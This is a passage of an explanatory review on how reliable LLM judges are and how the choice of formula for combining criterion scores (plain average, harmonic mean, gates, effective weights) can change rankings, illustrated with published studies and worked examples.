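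Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a model judge compares responses. They checked how fully a judge's scores on the listed criteria explained its overall verdict, and whether those scores measured different things.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* reports correlations above 0.93 between language model judges' scores for most criteria. Two scores with a correlation of 0.93 share about 86% of their variation (0.93²), so scoring these criteria separately adds little information to a single score. For one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B, the criterion scores explained less than 10% of the variation in overall verdicts.

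The high correlations could be partly genuine, as they could be in human ratings, but the unexplained verdicts are harder to justify. A judge whose verdict is largely unrelated to its criterion scores is either using a standard that isn't in the rubric or choosing inconsistently, and in both cases the scores don't explain why a response won.

### Coherence and helpfulness

A judge can also fail in a more basic way, by giving scores too unsteady to measure anything. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges with item response theory, which examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They treated each response as a student and each wording of the judge's prompt as a question. The four wordings were the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and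 one with a few synonyms.

For each wording, the chance that a response scores at least k is:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the response's underlying quality, and β_k is the quality at which it has an even chance of scoring k or more. A larger α means that the judge distinguishes more sharply between responses just above and just below that point. The researchers then calculated reliability:

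reliability = variation in estimated quality / (variation in estimated quality + uncertainty of the estimates)

By convention, 0.7 is acceptable. The table shows the results for helpfulness and coherence on HelpSteer2, and for coherence on SummEval:

| Judge | Helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Coherence, HelpSteer2 | Coherence, SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
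| GPT-4o mini | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

On HelpSteer2, every judge was less reliable on coherence than on helpfulness, and none reached 0.7. This is surprising at first, because coherence is mostly visible in the text, whereas scoring helpfulness requires understanding the request.

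The last column suggests that the judges weren't the main problem. All seven scored coherence reliably on SummEval's summaries, which came from much weaker systems and varied more in quality. HelpSteer2's responses were nearly all coherent, and the same ceiling effect had lowered its human annotators' kappa. The two data sets also used different instructions, so the ceiling may not explain the whole difference.

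The formula shows how a ceiling reduces reliability. Suppose α is 2 and β is −1, so a response whose quality is one standard deviation below average has an even chance of the top score. An average response then gets the top score 88% of the time, and one a standard deviation above average gets it 98% of the time. A researcher who sees a top score therefore learns almost nothing about which of these two responses received it.

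A longer rating scale can make language model judges more reliable. When Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale for naturalness with a five-point one on a set of conversations, the judges' reliability rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95. A seven-point scale did not consistently improve it further. More detailed prompts made the scores less sensitive to trivial changes in wording but hardly improved reliability.

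A reliable score may still measure the wrong quality. For example, a judge that scored coherence purely by length would give very consistent scores.

A judge's consistency also depends on how much interpretation a criterion needs. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* asked six judges yes/no questions about advice in areas such as finance, then repeated the questions for translations of the same text into five languages. Each judge's agreement with itself across languages (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.63 and 0.97 on whether a response explained its decision, but four of the six scored 0.36 or lower on whether it took account of the user's culture. Explanations are visible in the text, while a judge has to infer what a user's culture calls for. Judging intent match takes the same kind of inference when a prompt doesn't state its purpose.

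### Halo in essay scores

If model judges let one impression colour every score, evaluators need to know whether they do it more than people do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared model judges with people on students' essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Twelve model judges scored 977 Portuguese essays on five criteria, and 11 of them scored 1,400 English ones.

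To avoid counting genuine links between the criteria as halo, Sunkavalli used what remained after a statistical model had predicted each score:

residual = actual score − score predicted from the essay's quality, the rater's severity and the criterion's difficulty

Suppose the model predicts 120 out of 200 on each of five criteria and a judge gives 160 on all of them. The residual is then 40 on every criterion, as if the judge liked the essay overall. Sunkavalli measured this halo effect as the average correlation between residuals on different criteria.

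In the planned comparison, the judges showed more halo than human raters. Their average halo on the Portuguese essays was 0.264, compared with 0.148 for the human raters. The difference of 0.116 was just over the margin of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance. The human figure came from two sets of English essays that trained raters had scored on other criteria, because no comparable scores from individual people existed for the Portuguese essays.

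Sunkavalli then had the judges score those same two sets of English essays on the criteria the people had used, and analysed everyone's scores together. The result reversed:

| Comparison | Model judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays and criteria | 0.264 (average) | 0.148 (average) |
| Same essays and criteria, first set | 0.19 (median) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays and criteria, second set | 0.37 (median) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

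In both sets, no language model judge showed a stronger halo effect than the human rater who was more prone to it. The original comparison did not separate the difference between judges and people from the difference between two exams.

Besides the matching of exams, the statistical model also changed to include the judges' scores. People's halo then rose from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, although the human scores were the same as before. This probably happened because the model estimates an essay's quality from everyone who rated it. Suppose one rater scores an essay a point too high on every criterion. With two raters, the estimate rises by half a point, leaving the other half as apparent halo. With 13 raters, it rises by only a thirteenth of a point, so nearly the whole point remains as apparent halo.

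The joint analysis may therefore have overstated halo in the human ratings. Eleven of the 13 raters were model judges, so the estimate of each essay's quality mostly reflected the judges' opinion, and human disagreement with that opinion would look like halo. Giving the two groups equal weight would be fairer. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, and notes that the second comparison was not pre-registered and was made in response to a reviewer's concern about the first. Neither result shows whether model judges are better or worse than people at keeping criteria apart.

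The audit gives much clearer evidence that judges differ in severity. All 12 judges' scores for the Portuguese essays correlated similarly with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points out of 1,000. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points. A fluency score of 4 from one judge may therefore mean something quite different from a 4 from another judge or a newer version of the same one. Rescoring the same 20 essays after each update would have detected four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied.

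### One criterion per call

The simplest remedy is to ask for each score in a separate call to the model, so that the judge's scores for the other criteria are not in its context. AxBench used separate prompts for this reason. Sunkavalli tested this on six low-cost judges. Halo fell for five of them, and the median across all six fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

This is good evidence that separate calls help, although Sunkavalli added the test after the main study and did not show that the separated scores were more accurate. The extra work is modest, since five criteria need five short calls instead of one.

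Scoring each criterion in a separate call can't remove the whole problem. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 scored one criterion at a time but still took fluency points off for contradicted facts. It had no earlier scores to copy, so the text itself must have influenced it. In the rubric study by Rao and Callison-Burch, model judges still made the same mistakes as one another when they saw one criterion at a time.

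### Withholding the prompt

A judge that hasn't seen the request can't lower a response's fluency score for failing to meet it. GPT-3.5 could only have spotted the contradicted facts by comparing each text with its source. Without the source, the version in which Brian recommends Apple would have seemed well written. Similarly, a fluency judge that saw only Response X couldn't know that the employee had asked for something to send to clients.

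The argument is strong, but the direct evidence comes from the RankME experiment, which used crowd workers rather than model judges and separated the questions as well as hiding the data. An evaluator could easily run a cleaner test by having a model judge score the same responses for fluency with and without the prompt. If a response scores higher without the prompt, the judge was penalising something other than the prose.

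Withholding the prompt from the judge works less well for coherence than for fluency, because coherence can depend on the question. For example, "Both, but the second is cheaper" makes sense only as a reply. Withholding the prompt also doesn't stop fluency and coherence from influencing the intent score, and neither do the staged screens for human raters.

### Written exclusions

An evaluator can also tell the judge what to ignore. Such rules helped human raters in the steering study by Xenos and colleagues, but they barely helped the older model judges. When Hu and colleagues told judges to rely only on the given criterion, the improvement was slight and unstable. They also tried having judges list the relevant faults before scoring, check their own verdicts for stray considerations, or read the definitions of the other criteria. Each helped somewhat, but none had a generally significant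 effect.

Telling a judge to ignore a quality can't work if the rubric contradicts the instruction. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, found this fault in a coherence prompt they had reused from earlier research. They were testing a way of steering models towards or away from traits such as flattery, optimism and hallucination (making up facts), and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score each answer's coherence from 0 to 100. The prompt told it not to judge whether an answer was correct, and said that a completely incorrect answer could still score 100. But the prompt's description of a score of 100 required the answer to contain "no hallucinations or other signs of confusion".

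One of the test questions asks about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an invented animal. A model that replies with three orderly paragraphs of made-up facts has written a coherent answer. Under the old prompt, errors didn't count against the score but hallucinations did, so the judge could give this answer 100 or mark it down. The ambiguity is especially damaging when hallucination is one of the traits under study, because steering that changes how often a model invents facts could also appear to change its coherence.

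Razdan and Balamurugan wrote a new prompt and used it to rescore all 960 answers in their main comparison. They instructed the judge to ignore factual accuracy, helpfulness, politeness, morality and agreement with the user, and stated that a fabricated answer can still be coherent. They also listed what counts against coherence, including internal contradictions, disconnected sentences and confusing repetition.

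Their main finding didn't change. For each of the 12 combinations of model and trait, they compared answers with and without one component of the steering method, and found no clear difference in coherence. But the new scores could hardly have shown one, because 872 of the 960 answers (91%) scored exactly 100, including every answer in seven of the combinations.

The case also doesn't show how much the contradiction had distorted the old scores, because the researchers changed the judge as well as the prompt, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A difference between the old and new scores could come from the prompt, the model or both. The researchers acknowledge this, and that nobody compared either judge's scores with human ratings. Using each judge with each prompt would separate the two effects and take only 1,920 more calls, each returning a single number. The evaluator should also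 add some deliberately muddled answers, to check that the judge still marks down real incoherence, and pairs of true and invented answers with the same structure, to check that it ignores whether an answer is true.

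## How the way scores are combined changes the result

An evaluator who wants a single ranking has to combine the scores for each quality, and the choice of formula can change which response ranks first, even if raters scored every quality perfectly. For the payroll request, Response X scored 1 for intent match, 5 for fluency and 5 for coherence, while Response Y scored 3, 3 and 4.

### Average, harmonic mean and gate

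A low score pulls the harmonic mean down much further than the plain average, because the formula works with reciprocals:

harmonic mean = 3 / (1/intent + 1/fluency + 1/coherence)

A gate is a pass mark that no other score can make up for, here at least 3 for intent match.

| Rule | Response X | Response Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 11 / 3 = 3.67 | 10 / 3 = 3.33 | X |
| Harmonic mean | 3 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 2.14 | 3 / (0.33 + 0.33 + 0.25) = 3.27 | Y |
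| Gate on intent match | Rejected | Accepted | Y |

Each rule assumes a different trade-off between qualities. Under the plain average, an extra point of fluency always makes up for a lost point of intent match. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) explains that in a weighted average, the ratio of two weights gives the rise in one score that offsets a one-point fall in the other. If intent match counted for half the total and the other two qualities for a quarter each, X would score 3.00 and Y 3.25. Any weight above about 43% for intent match puts Y ahead. But even at 50%, X, the memo that no client may see, would tie with a response that scored 3 on everything, which the employee could at least edit and send.

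In a harmonic mean, how much a small improvement in one score raises the combined score depends on the scores themselves. For X, a small improvement in intent match raises the combined score 25 times as much as the same improvement in fluency. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) describes the harmonic mean as a stricter test because it heavily penalises methods that force a concept into a text at the expense of coherence.

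Good prose can still make up for missed intent when scores are combined with a harmonic mean. If a lenient rater gave X a 2 for intent match, its harmonic mean would be 3.33, just above Y's. The result also depends on where the scale starts. If the evaluator relabelled the same five points from 0 to 4, X's lenient scores would become 1, 4 and 4, and its harmonic mean would be 2.00, below Y's 2.25. Relabelling lowers both plain averages by one point, so it can't change their order.

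With a gate, high fluency and coherence scores can't make up for an intent-match score below the minimum, but the evaluator needs another rule to rank the responses that pass. If that rule is a plain average, a response that scores 3 for intent match and 5 for both fluency and coherence averages 4.33. It ranks above a response that scores 5 for intent match, 3 for fluency and 4 for coherence, which averages 4.

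### The order of averaging

An evaluator who tests a model on many prompts has to average over the prompts as well as over the qualities. With plain averages, the order makes no difference as long as every response has a score for every quality. With harmonic means, it can reverse a ranking. Here are two hypothetical models, scored from 0 to 2 for intent match, fluency and coherence:

| | First response | Second response | Average of the harmonic means | Harmonic mean of the averages |
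|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Model B | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Model A's first response misses the intent completely and its second is incoherent, so neither is useful and both have a harmonic mean of 0. But if the evaluator first averages each quality across the two responses, Model A gets 1 for intent, 2 for fluency and 1 for coherence, and the harmonic mean of those averages is 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 1), or 1.2. Each response's 0 is offset by the other's good score on the same quality, so Model A scores higher than a model whose responses were all partly useful.

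Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found the same problem in tests of classifiers. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items a classifier puts in a category that belong there) and recall (the share of the category's items it finds). Researchers were using two formulas under the name "macro F1". The first averages the F1 scores of the categories, while the second averages precision and recall across categories and then takes the harmonic mean. Opitz and Burst proved that the second score is never lower than the first and can be as much as 0.5 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, a classifier gets 200 items right and 10,000 wrong, with all its errors in the same direction. The first formula gives it 0.020 and the second 0.505.

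They recommend averaging the individual harmonic means, or at least stating which formula was used. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) adds that the harmonic mean of averages is harder to interpret.

The case for combining each response's scores before averaging across responses is even stronger for model responses, because a user receives one response at a time. Jørgensen and Hansen calculate AxBench's combined score this way, as do Yang and colleagues, so readers can't recover it from a table of each quality's average. Gates should also be applied to each response before averaging. Model A would pass a gate of 1 on its average intent match, although half of its responses score 0.

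### Stated weights and effective weights

Equal weights don't give each quality an equal say in a ranking. If models hardly differ in one quality, that quality can't do much to separate them, whatever its weight. Suppose three models get these average scores out of 5:

| Model | Intent match | Fluency | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.8 | 3.5 | 4.15 |
| Q | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.35 |
| R | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.55 |

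The average score ranks the models in the same order as their fluency scores, which is the reverse of their order for intent match. This could easily happen with underspecified prompts, because raters who don't know the user's purpose may give almost every response a high intent score.

Psychometricians in the late 1960s introduced a measure of how much each part of a composite score really counts:

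effective weight = covariance of (stated weight × score) with the composite / variance of the composite

Variance measures how widely scores spread, and covariance measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. The effective weights add up to 100%. In the example, fluency has an effective weight of 125% and intent match has −25%. The weight for intent match is negative because the models with better intent scores end up with worse totals. Paruolo and colleagues prefer a different measure, partly because a negative weight is hard to interpret.

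They illustrate the problem with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the scores are unrelated and have variances of 7, 1 and 1, publications account for 7/9 of the variation in the total, or 78%, and the other two for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of the other two, apparently a slip, since its own formula gives 1/9.)

Rescaling every score to the same variance fixes this problem, but qualities that rise and fall together still have more influence on the total. Suppose intent match, fluency and coherence have equal variances and equal weights, and fluency and coherence have a correlation of 0.7 with each other but are uncorrelated with intent match. The effective weights are then 23% for intent match and 39% for each of the others. An evaluator who scores two closely related aspects of prose therefore gives prose extra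 weight, perhaps unintentionally.

Adjusting the stated weights doesn't always give each component the intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that the stated weights hardly ever matched the components' real influence. In most cases, correlations between components meant that no set of positive weights could produce the importance the developers had intended.

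A ceiling effect reduces a quality's influence in the same way. Coherence scores in HelpSteer2 cluster near the top of the scale, so coherence would have an effective weight of only about 29% in an equal average with helpfulness. This suits an evaluator who cares mainly about intent, but coherence would gain weight if the models being tested differed more in coherence.

The same effects appear when developers train a model on several reward scores at once. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that combining two rewards without first putting them on a common scale gave one roughly ten times the other's influence on training. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that even after this scaling, positively correlated rewards increase each other's influence.

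### Adequacy and fluency in translation contests

Human ratings of machine translation show how much this matters in practice. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, used data from annual translation contests in which experts mark every error in a translation along with its type and severity. Each error carries a penalty, and the combined score is the sum of the penalties. The researchers also added up the penalties separately for adequacy (whether the translation conveys the meaning) and for fluency. They then compared every pair of competing systems:

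| Translation task | Pairs on which adequacy and fluency disagreed | Variance in adequacy | Variance in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2023 | 17 of 66 (26%) | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 35 of 105 (33%) | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| English to German, 2024 | 38 of 136 (28%) | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| English to Spanish, 2024 | 23 of 78 (29%) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Japanese to Chinese, 2024 | 20 of 78 (26%) | 0.40 | 0.10 |

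In more than a quarter of system pairs, one system was more adequate and the other more fluent. On average, the combined score ranked the more adequate system higher in 86% of these cases. The variance in adequacy, averaged over the five tasks, was three times the variance in fluency (0.36 compared with 0.12).

The larger variance may come from heavier penalties for adequacy errors, which reflect a judgement about what matters in a translation. Or the systems that happened to enter may simply have differed more in adequacy, which is not evidence that adequacy matters more.

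To separate the effect of the choice of systems from that of the penalties, Shayegh and colleagues built artificial systems from the existing translations. For each sentence, they gave the most adequate translation to one system, the next most adequate to another, and so on, then did the same for fluency. When adequacy and fluency disagreed in this more balanced set, the combined score matched adequacy 74% of the time instead of 86%. The choice of systems explains some of the lean towards adequacy, and the penalties probably explain much of the rest.

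The lean also affects which automatic metrics look best, because researchers test them against the combined score. In the original data, the metric CometKiwi 22 XXL ranked first of 13 at picking the better system in each pair. In the balanced set it fell to seventh, while the researchers' own version of another metric, MetricX, rose from seventh to third. The balanced set is artificial, and the researchers warn that results for single tasks are noisy, but the change is large enough to justify checking which systems a metric was tested on.

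The score leans towards adequacy partly because of the mix of systems being compared, and nobody chose that effect. In a contest between systems that differed mainly in style, the same formula would lean more towards fluency. The lean towards adequacy may still suit someone who cares more about meaning than style.

### Why one score can't serve both aims

*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) argues that a better formula would not remove the conflict between accuracy and naturalness in translation. Its example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". The translation "My teacher is nice" is natural English but loses the fact that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps that fact but sounds odd.

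Their proof treats accuracy as closeness in meaning to the source or to a trusted translation. Naturalness is how hard it would be to tell a system's whole output from text originally written in the target language. They then define:

A(N) = the highest accuracy possible for a system whose naturalness is at least N

Raising N can only rule out systems, so A(N) either stays the same or falls. Flamich and colleagues also show that, for common ways of measuring naturalness, the curve bends downwards, so each equal gain in naturalness reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

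This alone doesn't prove that the two aims conflict, because the curve could be flat. Proving a conflict depends on a separate argument that the standard for natural English shouldn't vary with the language a text was translated from. If the standard is the same for every source language, the most accurate system's output would match ordinary English only by an unlikely coincidence. But the conflict applies to a system's output as a whole, and many individual sentences have translations that are both accurate and natural.

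Adequacy and fluency can seem to be one quality because a weak system, which is far below the curve, can improve on both at once. A system close to the curve can gain on one only by losing on the other. In human ratings from the 2024 contest, adequacy and fluency rose together among the weaker systems but moved in opposite directions among the best, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. The company Unbabel's entry led on automatic metrics and was strong on adequacy, but its fluency suffered and human raters preferred other systems.

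Flamich and colleagues recommend plotting systems on two axes, accuracy and naturalness, instead of giving each system a single score, because users need different balances of the two. A legal translation should favour accuracy, while a novel may need to read more naturally.

The proof applies only partly to chatbot responses. A translator has to convey one particular meaning, but many different competitor analyses would suit the payroll firm's clients, and some would be very well written. X could therefore have addressed the right readers and still been polished.

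### Criteria that don't apply

Some criteria don't apply to every prompt, and a default score on them changes a response's average for reasons unrelated to what the model did. Suppose an evaluator adds a fourth scale for keeping to a word limit, and the payroll prompt doesn't set one. If both responses automatically get a 5, their plain averages rise to 4.00 and 3.75. If both get a 1, the averages fall to 3.00 and 2.75.

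The general rule is to leave the criterion out of both the total and the number it is divided by:

score = sum of (weight × score) for criteria that apply / sum of weights for criteria that apply

This gives X and Y their original scores of 3.67 and 3.33. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, scores yes/no requirements in a similar way. For each task, it divides the total weight of the requirements a report meets by the total weight of all the task's requirements. It then averages the results across tasks, so a task with 30 requirements counts the same as a task with five.

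The evaluator should decide which criteria apply before seeing any responses, so that a criterion can't be dropped because a model did badly on it. Leaving a criterion out also gives the remaining ones more weight. In the example, intent match makes up a quarter of the score when there is a word limit and a third when there isn't, so scores on the two kinds of prompt aren't strictly comparable.

A missing score is different from a criterion that doesn't apply. Intent match always applies, because every request has some purpose, but a rater may not know enough to score it. If the evaluator then averages only fluency and coherence, the result measures only the prose, and X gets a perfect 5. It is better to give that response no combined score and to report how often this happened.

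### The case for plain averages

Plain averages are simple to calculate and explain, and an error in one score has a limited effect on the result. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) uses them partly because scores near 0 or 1 don't dominate, as they would in an average of log-odds.

A mistaken zero affects the harmonic mean much more than the plain average. Jørgensen and Hansen found several responses that AxBench's judge had scored 0 for the target concept even though they matched it or came close. If a response deserves 2 on all three scales and the judge wrongly gives it 0 on one, its plain average falls from 2 to 1.33, but its harmonic mean falls to 0.

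Small judging errors lower the harmonic mean more than the plain average. Suppose every response is perfect, but the judge wrongly gives a 0 on each scale 5% of the time, independently. The plain average over many responses is 1.90. The harmonic mean is 2 when all three scores are right, which happens 86% of the time (0.95³), and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1.71. If the judge makes these errors equally often for every model, the ranking may stay the same, but a model whose style causes more errors would score unfairly low.

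There is also evidence that elaborate weighting adds little. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and the judgements on them fixed and changed only the method of combining them into a score. A simple weighted average gave the better of two responses the higher score 73.2% of the time with one judge and 73.0% with another. Three more complicated schemes, which grouped the criteria, reweighted them or did both, managed this 72.2–72.6% of the time with the first judge and 71.3–73.3% with the second.

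*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) seems to conflict with the result from Qian and colleagues. It used a language model to compare criteria in pairs and decide which mattered more, and the resulting weights improved accuracy by up to 5.79% over equal weights. But the simple average used by Qian and colleagues already included importance weights from 1 to 5, assigned by a model. Both results could therefore be right if rough weights are better than none and refining them adds little. Neither comparison tested a harmonic mean or a gate, so they don't show that a plain average is safe for a response like X.

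### Arguments for and against gates

Some faults should override a response's other scores, and a gate is the clearest way to make them do so. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses a harmonic mean "with a zero gate", so a response that fails on fluency, instruction following or the target concept scores 0 overall.

Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, argue that a program should apply the rules for combining scores, because a model judge may skip a step or enforce a cap inconsistently. In their method, a language model turns the rubric into a program with a fixed sequence of steps before anyone sees a response. The program might, for example, combine the scores for factual accuracy and completeness, then cap the result if the response is unsafe, so that strengths elsewhere can't raise it.

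On four sets of responses, this method matched the reference scores exactly more often than a standard judging prompt did, by 0.62 to 6.75 percentage points. It also beat a weighted average on all four. But its rank correlation with the reference scores was lower than the standard prompt's on HelpSteer2 (0.427 compared with 0.444) and on SummEval's relevance scores (0.386 compared with 0.424). The method includes more than gates, so the gains don't show what gates alone contribute.

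Gates are particularly useful in training. *GDPO* (2026) found that when one goal is much easier than another, a model often pursues the easy one regardless of the weights. One solution is to make the easier reward depend on the harder one. For instance, a developer could reward fluency only in responses that match the user's intent.

The main objection to gates is that they turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in outcome. Suppose raters give Y a 3 for intent match two-thirds of the time and a 2 otherwise. Under averaging, Y's overall score changes little, from 3.33 to 3.00, but a gate with a minimum of 3 rejects Y a third of the time. Raters often disagree by a point, so this would be common for any response near the minimum. Averaging several raters' intent scores before applying the gate reduces the problem.

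A gate also works only if the score it uses is accurate. If a halo effect raises X's intent score to 3, X passes the gate, and its average of 4.33 easily beats Y's.

### Reporting the scores separately

An evaluator can avoid choosing a formula by publishing each score and ruling out only the systems that another system dominates. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. Y dominates a response with scores of 3, 2 and 4, so the evaluator can reject that response without choosing weights. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, so both remain, and readers choose between them based on their needs.

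*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) develops a statistical version of this idea. This version can combine human ratings, which only rank texts, with automatic scores, for which the size of a difference is also meaningful. It also tests whether a result is likely to hold for new prompts. The paper compared human-written text with the output of five methods for choosing a model's next word, and the human text was among those that no other dominated.

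However, this approach often doesn't produce a winner. It wouldn't eliminate X if no other response were as well written, even though the employee can't use X. The evaluator could first discard responses that don't match the user's intent well enough, including X, and then report the remaining responses' scores without combining them.

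## Whether composite scores overstate quality on different kinds of prompt

If the payroll employee had typed only "Write a competitor analysis", the memo for sales managers would have broken no instruction. Raters could fairly give it full marks for task completion, following constraints, and prose. The average would be far higher than the employee's own score. A composite score like this overstates quality, possibly more for some kinds of prompt than for others.

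The most direct evidence comes from several 2026 studies by Gang Peng, a computer scientist at Huizhou University in China. Peng founded the company that develops the prompting method the studies test, and so has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary evaluations overrate responses to short prompts. Peng disclosed this interest and published the data.

### Short and structured prompts

For the first study, in March, Peng prepared 60 tasks in Chinese, 20 each in business, technical explanation and travel planning. Each task had a short prompt of 5 to 15 words and a structured prompt covering eight elements of the user's intent: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how it should feel. One short prompt was for an analysis of competition in China's new energy vehicle market. The structured version specified an audience of senior car executives making strategic decisions,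 2024 data, the market shares of the top five brands and a length of about 2,000 words. A third version gave the details as raw code, which the models handled badly.

Three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max and Kimi, answered every version, which made 540 responses. DeepSeek-V3 then judged them all from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Five went into a composite. The sixth, goal alignment, was Peng's measure of intent match:

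| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 5 | Audience, purpose, depth and format all match, and the user could use the response immediately |
| 4 | The response achieves the main goals, with small gaps in depth or detail |
| 3 | The response completes the task but points in the wrong direction |
| 2 | The response is generic, and the user would need three or more follow-up prompts |
| 1 | The response is irrelevant or misses the purpose completely |

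The composite favoured the short prompts, while goal alignment favoured the structured ones:

| Criterion | Short prompts | Structured prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 4.983 | 4.644 |
| Structure | 4.994 | 4.972 |
| Specificity | 4.311 | 4.017 |
| Keeping to constraints | 5.000 | 4.467 |
| Overall quality | 4.900 | 4.533 |
| Composite (average of the five above) | 4.838 | 4.527 |
| Goal alignment | 4.344 | 4.606 |

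The median goal alignment score was 5 for both kinds of prompt, so the difference comes from the weaker responses. The judge scored 41 of the 180 responses to short prompts at 3, compared with only 5 of the 180 responses to structured prompts. In one business task, the user needed a practical guide to deciding on penalties, but the short prompt produced a literary essay on the tension between law and morality. The judge gave the essay 4 for overall quality and 2 for goal alignment.

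The responses DeepSeek-V3 judged included some of its own, and it gave these nearly full marks for goal alignment whichever prompt they answered. It may have favoured itself, or its responses may have been the best. In either case, these high scores don't explain the structured prompts' lead, which widens from 0.26 to 0.36 when DeepSeek's responses are left out.

### Constraints that nobody set

Every response to a short prompt got a 5 for keeping to constraints, because the short prompts contained none. Peng argues that these automatic 5s inflated the composite scores for short prompts and that their lead is therefore spurious.

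The automatic 5s for constraints are a flaw, but they explain only a small part of the short prompts' lead. Without that criterion, the short prompts average 4.797 and the structured prompts 4.542, so the gap narrows from 0.31 to 0.26. If the structured prompts had also received an automatic 5 for constraints, the short prompts would still have led by 0.20.

Some of the remaining gap may have a similar cause. A response can complete a ten-word request more easily than one with a word count, a method and five required sections, so task completion scores also favour prompts that ask for little. The same may be true of overall quality. Specificity is harder to explain this way, since it concerns how concrete the response is. Peng suggests that the judge favoured the shorter, more polished responses that short prompts produced. Those responses may also really have been more specific, in which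 case they deserved their higher composite scores.

Goal alignment isn't a neutral standard for settling this. Peng says the judge didn't know which kind of prompt a response answered, but the scoring instructions included the prompt and gave different rules for the two kinds. The judge had to guess the most likely intent behind a simple prompt, but for a structured one it had to check the response against the stated details. The same response could therefore earn different scores depending on which prompt the judge saw. Peng acknowledges that the study had no independent statement of what each user wanted, and that some of the structured prompts' advantage may come from giving the judge more information.

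### Business, technical and travel tasks

A follow-up study by Peng (2026), in *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?*, gives both scores for each kind of task. These are the Chinese results:

| Task | Short: composite | Short: goal alignment | Structured: composite | Structured: goal alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 4.78 | 3.82 | 4.37 | 4.50 |
| Technical | 4.88 | 4.42 | 4.65 | 4.78 |
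| Travel | 4.86 | 4.80 | 4.56 | 4.53 |

For short prompts, the composite score was almost the same for all three kinds of task, while goal alignment varied by nearly a full point. Structure raised goal alignment for business and technical tasks but lowered it for travel tasks.

Peng attributes this to ambiguity. A request to analyse the online education market could call for a five-sentence overview or a 10,000-word investment report, depending on who is asking, whereas a request for a Tokyo itinerary means much the same thing to everyone. Adding details to the travel prompt therefore clarified little and gave the judge more ways to find fault.

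This explanation is sensible and fits the contextualized evaluation study's finding that many prompts allow very different good answers. But Peng didn't measure how ambiguous each prompt was. Business and travel tasks also differ in length, difficulty and how often similar texts appear in a model's training data, and any of these could have contributed.

### English and Japanese

The follow-up repeated the experiment in English and Japanese with the same three models and the same judge. This time the short prompts won on goal alignment as well:

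| Language | Short: composite | Structured: composite | Short: goal alignment | Structured: goal alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.84 | 4.53 | 4.34 | 4.61 |
| English | 4.13 | 2.90 | 4.49 | 4.23 |
| Japanese | 4.70 | 4.17 | 4.64 | 4.44 |

In a later theoretical paper, *Intent Signal Theory*, Peng (2026) says that the advantage of structured prompts survives translation into all three languages. The table contradicts this, because in English and Japanese the structured prompts beat only the versions written as raw code.

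The composite score was sometimes lower than the goal alignment score. For short English travel prompts, the composite averaged 3.29 and goal alignment averaged 4.98. Peng's note on these figures describes them as inflation of the composite, even though the composite was 1.69 points lower.

Subtracting one score from the other is a crude test anyway, because a 4 on one scale may not mean the same as a 4 on the other. A better measure compares the difference between the two scores for short prompts with the same difference for structured ones:

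relative overstatement = (composite − goal alignment) for short prompts − (composite − goal alignment) for structured prompts

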